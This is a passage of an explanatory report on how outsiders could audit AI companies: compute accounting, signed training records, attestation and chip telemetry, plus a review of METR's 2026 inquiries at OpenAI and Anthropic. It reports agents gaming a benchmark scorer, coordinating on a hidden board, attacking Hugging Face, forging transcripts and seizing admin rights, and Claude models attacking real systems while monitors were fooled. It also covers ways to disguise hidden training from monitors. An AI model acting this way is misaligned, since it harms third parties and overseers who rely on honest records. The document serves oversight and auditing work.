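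| Chip-hours in the month | Company's scheduler log | Provider's activity record |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 12.62 million | 13.10 million |
| Idle or under repair | 1.78 million | 1.30 million |
| Total | 14.40 million | 14.40 million |

The busy hours differ by 480,000, exactly the size of the alleged run. Real records would not match so neatly, because technicians test chips, engineers start small jobs by hand, and two systems may count a crashed job differently. The auditor should measure the usual difference in other months before treating this one as suspicious.

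Electricity use provides another check. At the earlier estimate of 1.39 kilowatts for a busy chip, and an assumed 0.4 kilowatts for an idle one, the scheduler log implies that the computers used 18.25 gigawatt-hours. With the run included, the meter would read 18.73, or 2.6% more. An error in either assumption could explain a difference that small. Readings from individual racks would be much more convincing. The 2,000 chips would fill about 250 servers. If the log lists those servers as idle for ten days, they should have drawn about 0.8 megawatts, whereas during the run they would have drawn 2.8.

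An invoice would reveal the job only if the provider charges by use. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, the bill would be $1.2 million higher than the scheduler log implies. Storage records might also help, because a training run normally saves copies of the model as it goes.

These checks would not expose a job logged under an innocuous name, because the totals would still agree. To look for such jobs, the auditor could list every job that used more than 1,000 chips for over a day and ask to see its data and output. There may be only a few dozen. But the list would miss a run split into 20 jobs of 100 chips, and the PCAOB warns auditors not to project results from hand-picked items to the rest.

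The method also fails if the company leaves a whole cluster out of its inventory. The auditor should compare the inventory with chip purchases and rental contracts, and if possible count the machines.

### Why not repeat the training?

Even with the same data, code and settings, a second training run will rarely produce the same weights. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the answer. For example, with rounding to three significant figures, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in the rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. The order varies between runs on thousands of chips, and the small differences grow over millions of steps. A mismatch between the original weights and those from the second run is therefore not evidence of tampering.

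*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives two further objections to repeating a whole run. It would cost as much as the original, and the developer probably wouldn't want to reveal the data and settings. In the paper's alternative, the auditor reruns only short segments between saved models, so the differences stay small enough for a meaningful comparison.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) calculates how many segments of a training run an auditor needs to check. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated, checking *k* at random finds at least one fake with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With 10% fabricated, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. The trainer must have committed to the saved models before learning which segments the auditor will pick. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, which are tiny compared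 with a frontier model, and their full system rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs.

Auditors can also check every segment in ways that take less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) suggests looking for abrupt changes in the model's error rate and plotting how far the weights moved between saved versions. Auditors can repeat the training exactly if the company logged its rounding decisions during the original run, but they can't create that log afterwards. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) used such logs to repeat training exactly for models up to GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

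These checks test whether a disclosed run took place as described, but they can't find a run that the company didn't disclose. A more useful check in the invented case is to compare the hash of the last saved model from the official run with the hash of the model the chatbot uses. If the hashes differ, something changed between the two. The change may only have been quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. Cesarano and Monperrus note that steps like this can be repeated exactly, so the auditor can redo the conversion and see whether the hashes then match. If they still differ, the company needs to explain the remaining difference.

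### What requires running the model

Records could show whether the chief executive ordered the training run, which data it used and who has an account. A written order would be good evidence of intent even if the training failed. But somebody would have to run the finished model to find out how strongly it favours him and in which conversations, because the records cannot show this.

METR's July 2026 proposal covers both kinds of evidence. METR wrote it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it is about AI systems that misbehave without anyone telling them to. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to:

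- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- have an AI model search the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

METR also recommends ablation for the most thorough investigations. Investigators remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. In the invented case, this could show whether a particular set of conversations caused the favouritism. Repeating the full run would take another 480,000 chip-hours each time, so investigators would probably try ablation on a smaller model first. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

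The same access would suit an investigation of an alleged secret loyalty. METR's main questions are what motivated the model and how training produced that motive. But investigating the chief executive also requires his messages and the approval records, because a model can be biased in his favour without his having asked for it.

### Who should do the audit?

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the company, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades is the audit's overall grade, so an outside firm with an excellent reputation would still score badly if it relied on logs the company could edit.

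Auditors need AI to read millions of transcripts. If they use the accused company's model, it may have the same blind spots as the model under investigation, or even the same loyalty. Adding more copies helps little. By Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula, *n* reviewers whose mistakes have a correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, five copies are equivalent to about 1.7 independent reviewers, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than two. It would be safer to use another developer's model and have people read the important passages.

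*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal on access and payment. It recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that payment never depend on the findings. Because an auditor may still hope to be rehired, it also recommends that someone other than the company pay for audits at its two highest levels of assurance. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a continuous one several million dollars a year. A board committee could reduce the conflict of interest by paying in advance from a budget that the chief executive doesn't control.

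To protect trade secrets, auditors can work at the company's offices on monitored computers, with each auditor seeing only part of the material. But the company should not be able to watch their tests or searches. In the invented case, an executive who saw the auditor search for one job number could work out what the employee had said.

If the company claims the 2,000 chips were running a classified project, a team member with a security clearance could confirm the dates and the number of chips without telling the others what the project was. Export controls can also prevent foreign nationals on the team from seeing some records.

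### What a clean result means

If an audit with full access would confirm a true allegation 80% of the time and never produce a false alarm, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. That would lower an investigator's estimate that the allegation is true from 31% to about 8%. If the company chose the records, however, a guilty company would leave out the damaging ones, so the audit might confirm a true allegation only 10% of the time. The ratio would then be 0.9, and the estimate would fall only to about 29%.

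A record with a valid hash or signature can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a system that stopped reading web files at 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses, it had saved exactly that much. The hashes were correct but probably covered only the beginning of each file. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that auditors state, for every important record, whether the collection finished, what it was drawn from, and what they left out and why.

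The choice of scope can have the same effect. According to METR's statement on its 2026 inquiry at OpenAI, reposted by beSpacific (2026), earlier incidents from training were outside the scope, so the inquiry could not have cleared the company of those.

Letting the auditor choose a random sample is better than letting the company choose, but the sample will probably miss a single hidden job. If the company ran 10,000 jobs that month, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including the hidden one. Adding up all the chip-hours is more likely to reveal it.

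Brundage and colleagues say that audits at their first two levels cannot detect undisclosed training runs. The third level could detect major runs if the compute accounting is good enough. Only the fourth, which they considered infeasible in January 2026, could detect relatively small ones like the invented run. But these levels describe general audits, in which the auditors don't know where to look, and the search is far easier when an employee supplies the month and the number of chips.

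If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. A company that withholds all its scheduler logs may be protecting its research plans, but that explanation is much weaker if it hands over the logs for February and April and withholds those for March.

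## How much did outside investigators learn inside AI companies in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each invited outside investigators to examine internal records. The investigators were studying misbehaving AI agents and the pace of research, not misconduct by executives, but their inquiries still show what an outside team can learn when a company lets it in and sets most of the terms. The OpenAI inquiry is the best documented and is described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

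### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, and many agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents found a shared storage area and used it as a message board, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

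### Terms of the inquiry

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. That amount is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the whole cost of a limited audit.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had proposed in July for any such inquiry. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The answer partly suited the company, because impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating, but the question was reasonable.

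The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but they spent six days there over three visits. They wrote a report after each visit, and OpenAI twice invited them back, first to answer questions about how it had put the data together and then to fill gaps they had pointed out. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. With the larger set, the investigators corrected some mistakes. For example, they had thought a name that kept appearing on the board referred to a phase of a project, but it belonged to an agent.

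The investigators' other main source was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the board. Most entries were fragments of files, so they amounted to only about 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not query the main model, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

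### Checking for missing and altered records

An investigator whose data all comes from the company has to find out what is missing. METR's team could do this because it had two records of the same events, the message board and the agents' transcripts. The team picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of that activity, because many were missing short stretches and some ended early.

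A sample of 100 supports that conclusion but not a much stronger one. Even if all 100 messages had turned up, the team could have concluded from the sample alone, with 95% confidence, only that the true share was at least 97%. The check also misses any agents that never wrote to the board. Some agents exchanged files through outside services, although the team's searches suggested that this was a small part of the traffic.

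The missing few per cent could matter a great deal in a search for one person's instruction, though they hardly affect the account of an attack by 700 agents. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. Someone who wrote ten of them would have had a 1.6% chance of appearing in the sample.

Some of the records were also false. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to tamper with them. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, an agent's command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

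METR thinks the true share is somewhat higher, since its automated search missed several cases the team knew about. The team looked for subtler or larger alterations and found none, but a successful one might leave no trace in the transcript. METR's best argument against a large hidden alteration is that the agents would probably have made some intermediate attempts first, and the team saw none.

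The board's contents are slightly less certain, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. In the transcripts, agents sometimes tried to delete messages but never succeeded. However, the team had no transcripts from the later days, when deletion would have been easier.

### AI agents as research assistants

Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens each, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model.

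The assistants made ordinary mistakes: one left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, the assistant that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second assistant, asked to review the write-up, suggested that it might be too harsh because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

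Anthropic found a similar weakness in monitors it was testing. When it ran them on the transcript of a Claude model that had attacked real systems, the monitors classified the attack as harmless because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

METR's team spot-checked what it could and found no deliberate lies, but acknowledged that it might have missed some. The team could not have done the work in six days without AI assistance.

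### What the inquiry established

The team's firmest findings are on numbers and dates. The team could show when the board began, how agents joined it, and when the attack started and faded. Hugging Face reported that it cut off access on 13 July, which is consistent with the transcripts. The team could also show that the agents had organised themselves. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

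The findings on motive are less certain. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, and that they joined in although they recognised it was outside their task. These conclusions rely on the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, which can omit or misstate the model's reasons for acting.

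On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests, and reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its staff had rerun the most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. METR's team could not do the same with OpenAI's main model because nobody would run it for them.

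The agreed scope left out several questions that an outsider would want answered. The team did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation. The scope also excluded the earlier incidents from training, which went back to May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

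### Is this independence?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the work. METR states that the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The noted removals include some context on how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the team paraphrased others.

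In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR could not be one. The essay is about METR's planned role at Anthropic, but most of it applies equally to the work at OpenAI. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that the company can't take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

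The investigators had already conceded part of this in a footnote. They wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again, and that these considerations affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. They also thought early access for outsiders was very valuable, and that OpenAI's openness to requests for more data had set a strong precedent.

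Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because companies rarely make standard claims that anyone could cleanly check and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. If so, outsiders need to see the evidence and shouldn't have to rely on an evaluator's judgment.

The published report is more candid than a captive investigator's would be. It gives the number of agents that joined the attack, describes their attempts to deceive the scorer, and lists its own weaknesses at length. But this candor doesn't resolve Gyges's point about authority, because OpenAI could have declined to invite the team back after the first two days. The public would then have had conclusions based on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

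### Inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic had more time and, in the main published case, heavier redaction.

| Inquiry | Length | Evidence open to METR | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine researchers | A detailed account, with few important redactions by METR's reckoning |
| How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff | Internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use; about 15 interviews | The main conclusions, without most of the evidence for them |
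| Four attacks by Claude models | Eight weeks at first, extendable | Transcripts, including some from outside the dates of the attacks; staff who may share confidential information | Nothing from METR by 23 November |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

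Readers can therefore see how large the gap is but can't assess the hidden evidence behind it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the public calculation gives a speed-up of 1.9 times. That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices of method, and is 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. A sceptic could accept these figures and still doubt the conclusion. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an honest second reader might have reached a different conclusion.

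Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. But that pilot assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies, and data on how fast a company is improving its models is much more useful to a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps some information private because it is commercially sensitive or malicious actors could use it, and offers evaluators deep access instead.

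The access did reveal something the public could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

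The public sentence was defensible but less alarming than the private discussion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. An evaluator that cared only about staying on good terms with Anthropic would probably have published at a less sensitive time.

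Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave Anthropic credit for allowing the inquiry and accepted the redactions as a necessary tradeoff. He also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let someone whose access Anthropic can't revoke see the evidence.

Anthropic's first search for the Claude attacks, of about 141,000 transcripts, was incomplete. Its staff found the fourth attack in August while gathering material for METR's inquiry, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR's findings were not on its list of publications on 23 November, and its homepage featured none on 5 December.

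### If the suspects were executives

OpenAI's managers had reasons to want the truth about their agents, since they would have to prevent the next attack. The chief executive in the hypothetical case would instead want to hide the training run, and could use each of the terms that OpenAI set to do so.

He could start by limiting the dates the investigation covers. OpenAI chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which is a fair reason, and he could give an equally fair one for dates that leave out the ten days in March. He could also have the private model deactivated and encrypted, as a prudent company might do with any dangerous model, and redact how it was trained as a trade secret. OpenAI withheld some similar information about its main model without much damage to METR's conclusions, but when investigators suspect a secret loyalty,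 they mainly want to know how the model was trained.

Investigators would also have less evidence of misuse by executives. The agents wrote down their reasons before they acted and coordinated on a board that OpenAI could copy, whereas executives can talk in person. Someone who knows the monitoring well may also be able to avoid it. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR's October summary.

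The nine researchers who helped METR at OpenAI described how software behaved, but the engineers who ran the job in March would be giving evidence against the person who can dismiss them. These engineers would need at least written permission to share confidential information, as Anthropic has given its staff. The investigators would need the same right as METR to disclose each redaction and whether a conclusion depends on it. Above all, the agreement would have to be with someone the chief executive can't overrule, such as a committee of independent directors. If he negotiated it himself, he could end the inquiry after the first two days.

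## Could AI companies' claims be made checkable in advance?

METR's team at OpenAI worked from records that OpenAI had kept for its own purposes and could decline to hand over. A company could instead create records that it can't later alter without detection and that outsiders could check without learning its secrets. Nobody has such a system for frontier training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) notes that regulators have to rely on self-reporting because no technical check exists on what developers say about their training runs. The components of such a system are more developed, especially those for showing which model is answering the public.

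### Commitments

An auditor's hash can't reveal changes made before the audit. The company could solve this by making a commitment, which means hashing each file when it is created and giving the hash to an outsider, who records the date. The hash doesn't disclose the file, but if the company later produces a different file, its hash won't match the recorded one. A system prompt is short enough that someone could guess the wording and check the guess against the hash, so the company should add a long random number to the text before hashing it.

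A company can also commit to millions of files with a single hash. It hashes each file, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. To prove later that one conversation was in a dataset of a million, the company shows that conversation and the 20 hashes that link it to the root, and keeps the rest private. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that developers publish a hash covering the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights before each run.

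If the company in the invented case had committed to its chatbot's weights in February, investigators could be sure they had the real pre-March version for comparison. But a commitment shows only that a file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, so the company could still commit to a clean dataset and train on another one.

### Which model is answering?

Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about what it is running, links a commitment to a working machine. Gloria Z (2026) explains the usual method in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it and stores the results where later software can't rewrite them. When an auditor asks what is running, the chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign those hashes and a random number the auditor has just supplied. The random number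 stops the operator from replaying an old report. The auditor then compares the hashes with those of reviewed software.

Weights usually arrive separately from the software, so they need another check. In the design from *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the attested software contains the hashes of the approved weight files and won't start the model if the files don't match. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses one signature to cover the model, the system prompt, the inputs and the answer, so an outsider could check whether a particular answer came from the published prompt. One of the measures against secret loyalties in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is to stop anyone from swapping a deployed model's weights or prompt.

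Some companies already sell attestation. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a Microsoft Azure service publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model and system prompt. The AI developer Cohere offers measurements of the software that runs its models. Gloria Z describes products from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil that use attestation mainly to assure users that the operator can't read their messages.

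*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found in September that the biggest AI services, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, did not offer attested answers through their standard developer interfaces. Ansari estimates that the technology is two to three years from wide use and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. Speed is a minor obstacle, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

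Anyone relying on attestation still has to trust the chip maker, because whoever controls its signing keys could produce false reports. Attestation is also weaker against someone with physical access to the chips. Its designers mostly wanted to protect customers from a cloud provider's staff, but here the suspect may own the machines. Attestation would therefore be stronger evidence if the company rented its chips from a provider that had no reason to help it cheat.

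A valid report can also cover bad software. Gloria Z notes that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it warned about settings that affect the program but are missing from the hashes. *Is private inference real yet?*, a set of audits, found in May 2026 that every model in one group offered by the provider Redpill ran on a development version with a back door that let the operator log in, even though the hashes were accurate.

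Auditors can check a model's answers by regenerating them, which requires no special chips. The company logs each prompt, answer and random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model regenerates some of the answers with the same seeds, which should give nearly identical text. *DiFR* (2025) distinguished a model with coarsely rounded weights from the original almost perfectly using 300 tokens. A hidden system prompt should also cause a mismatch, because the auditor would regenerate the answer without it.

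This check requires a separate server that holds the company's weights and its users' messages, so the company gives up more secrecy than it would with attestation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes such a server, designed to catch people smuggling weights out inside ordinary answers. The paper reports tests on models of up to 30 billion weights and warns that the check will also flag innocent bugs.

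### Signed training records

A model with a secret loyalty would pass all these checks if the company had committed to that model. To find out how the weights were produced, an auditor needs a record of the training.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built software that creates a record of a model's training. Each time training changes the weights, the software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, along with a hash of the data. It signs the entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove an entry without breaking the chain. It also repeats randomly chosen updates to check that the declared procedure gives the recorded result. A verifier can then ask whether a particular example was used in training. The record can keep undeclared data private, but it would still reveal that the company had used some.

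Liu and Sharma tested this on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. The largest run took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. If the same held at frontier scale, recording the invented run would take about 91,000 extra chip-hours. A harder problem is that the signing program runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it, which is a strong assumption when the trainer is a frontier AI company.

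*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by having a third party run the training and sign the record. Customers submit data and settings but can't run their own code, which makes the record more trustworthy but rules out frontier work. The platform is a proof of concept that handles only small, standard jobs.

For the random reruns of training segments described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer publish a root covering the saved versions after each pass through the data. A number that didn't exist when the root was published, such as the hash of the next block on a public blockchain, then determines which segments to rerun. The trainer keeps the saved versions needed for those segments and deletes the others, which greatly reduces storage.

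Whoever reruns a segment normally sees the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing what went into it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run and that a working prototype could be ready in about three years. They say the prevailing estimate had been a slowdown of around 500,000 times. The new figures come from calculations rather than a complete system, and the paper lists 13 open problems.

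The design also covers only the pretraining of one type of model, while the invented allegation is about fine-tuning. Existing tools are closer to being useful for fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days, and frontier models can be many times larger.

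### Could a company prove that no secret run took place?

A perfect record of one training run can't show whether the company left out another. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* how compute accounting could support a company's claim that no forbidden run took place. Verifiers confirm as much of the company's declared work as they can, and the company then argues that the remaining chip time was too little for a forbidden run.

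Over 400 hours, or a little under 17 days, a cluster of 2,500 chips has a capacity of 1,000,000 chip-hours. Suppose the company declares 940,000 of them, leaving 60,000, or 6%, unaccounted for. Repairs and idle time could easily explain the gap, but the table shows what else might fit in it.

| Hidden activity | Chip-hours | Would it fit in 60,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The invented run: 2,000 chips for ten days | 480,000 | No, it is eight times too large |
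| The same 2,000 chips for 30 hours | 60,000 | Exactly |
| A private copy of a model on one eight-chip server for all 400 hours | 3,200 | Yes, 18 times over |
| Fine-tuning a model of a trillion weights on 60,000 conversations | About 170 | Yes, about 350 times over |

The estimate in the last row uses the number of conversations Lamerton and Roger needed for their narrow loyalty. It assumes 1,000 tokens per conversation, six calculations per weight for each token, and chips working at 30% of a rated speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the run would take up less than 3% of the gap. Compute accounting could therefore prove the employee wrong about the size of the run without ruling out a secret loyalty.

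The 60,000 figure also depends on the declared hours being real. To hide the hypothetical run, the company would have to fake 420,000 of its 940,000 declared chip-hours, or 45%. If it made up whole jobs to do this, an auditor who picked six declared chip-hours at random and reran the work would have a 97% chance of finding a fake.

Exaggerating real jobs is harder to catch. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ calculations might perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the company claimed that all its jobs did this and none did, a third of the declared time, about 313,000 chip-hours, would be free for something else. Adding the 60,000 gives 373,000, which is still too little for the invented run but much closer. Rerunning a job would confirm its result whether or not the original repeated calculations, so the auditor would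 also have to time the rerun.

Real companies are much bigger than the one in this example. A site with 200,000 chips has 48 million chip-hours in ten days, and the invented run would use 1% of them. Gloria Z calculates that even at a site with 10,000 chips, an unexplained 1% of chip-hours could in about 100 days add up to 10²⁴ calculations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty.

### Telling training from other work

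One way to check the declared list is to measure what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted in April that nobody had systematically tested such measurements against deliberate disguise. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reported such a test in June.

Nvidia's chips report their own power use, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Researchers collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. They used the data to build a program that recognises when a chip is training a model, which takes about three times as much energy per token as running one. The program was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

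The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the program in response. They tried 20 families of evasion, including making training resemble other work and mixing the two. The program learned to recognise every disguise it had seen. In the first four rounds, it also detected new ones between 59% and 100% of the time. The 43% to 87% range mentioned earlier comes from the fifth round, when the evader could study the program. Disguised LoRA fine-tuning was the hardest to detect. Attempts to hide training on several chips at once almost always failed.

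False alarms would accumulate quickly in a real data centre. Suppose a company declares 10,000 jobs in a month that only run models, and one is secretly training a model. If the program checks each job once, it will raise about 306 false alarms and probably one real one. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 32 (the 98.9% detection rate divided by the 3.06% false-alarm rate), which is strong evidence by the standards of this subject, yet only about one alarm in 300 would be real. Checking a job repeatedly may not help much, because an innocent job that looks like training once may look like it every time. A cluster of alarms from 250 servers over ten days would be more convincing.

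The study used at most eight chips at a time. It also assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings, but a company that owns the machines might be able to alter them.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns what a company's declared work looks like from reference readings of the electric current supplied to the chips, then flags anything else. Legitimate work missing from these readings can cause false alarms. Missing hidden training is more dangerous, and this can happen if the reference readings include some of it. Suppose the monitor sets its threshold so that 1% of the reference readings would trigger an alarm. If as little as 1% of those readings came from hidden training, the threshold would rise to the level of training, and the monitor would start to miss it. The monitor would also raise fewer false alarms, so it would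 appear to be working well. An outsider should therefore supervise the collection of the reference readings.

### Hardware that enforces the rules

A hardware-enabled guarantee would make the readings harder to fake. In one version Scher and Thiergart describe, a small secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare the AI chip's memory with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Companies could fit these cases to existing chips, but both sides would have to trust the design. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that such devices were two to five years away.

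Verifiers could also monitor a data center's cables instead of its chips. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines devices that copy the traffic entering and leaving groups of servers. It estimates that the parts needed to stop data from bypassing these devices would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. That estimate comes from a three-week literature survey, and nobody has built the full system.

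| Mechanism | What it proves | Whom one must still trust | Cost to secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A file existed by a date and has not changed | Whoever recorded the date | Almost none | Available now |
| Attestation | A machine loaded approved software, weights and prompt | The chip maker, anyone with physical access, and the software's reviewers | Reviewers see the software | On sale, but not from the largest AI services |
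| Rerunning answers | The declared model and prompt produced the sampled answers | Whoever runs the checking server and keeps the logs | High, because the server holds weights and messages | Tested on models of up to 30 billion weights |
| Signed training record | The declared data and procedure produced the weights | The signing software, or the platform that runs it | Moderate, because a full check needs the data | Tested on models of up to 2 billion weights |
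| Rerunning training segments | The sampled segments happened as recorded | Whoever reruns them | High without zero-knowledge proofs | Tested on small models |
| Compute accounting | Too little chip time remains for a run above a certain size | Whoever counts the chips and confirms the declared jobs | Reveals how the company divides its computing | The method is simple, but confirming the jobs is not |
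| Chip telemetry | A chip is probably training | Whoever protects the readings | Low, because the readings contain no code or data | Tested on up to eight chips |
| Hardware-enabled guarantee | The chip followed set rules | The designers and makers of the device | Low in principle | Years away |

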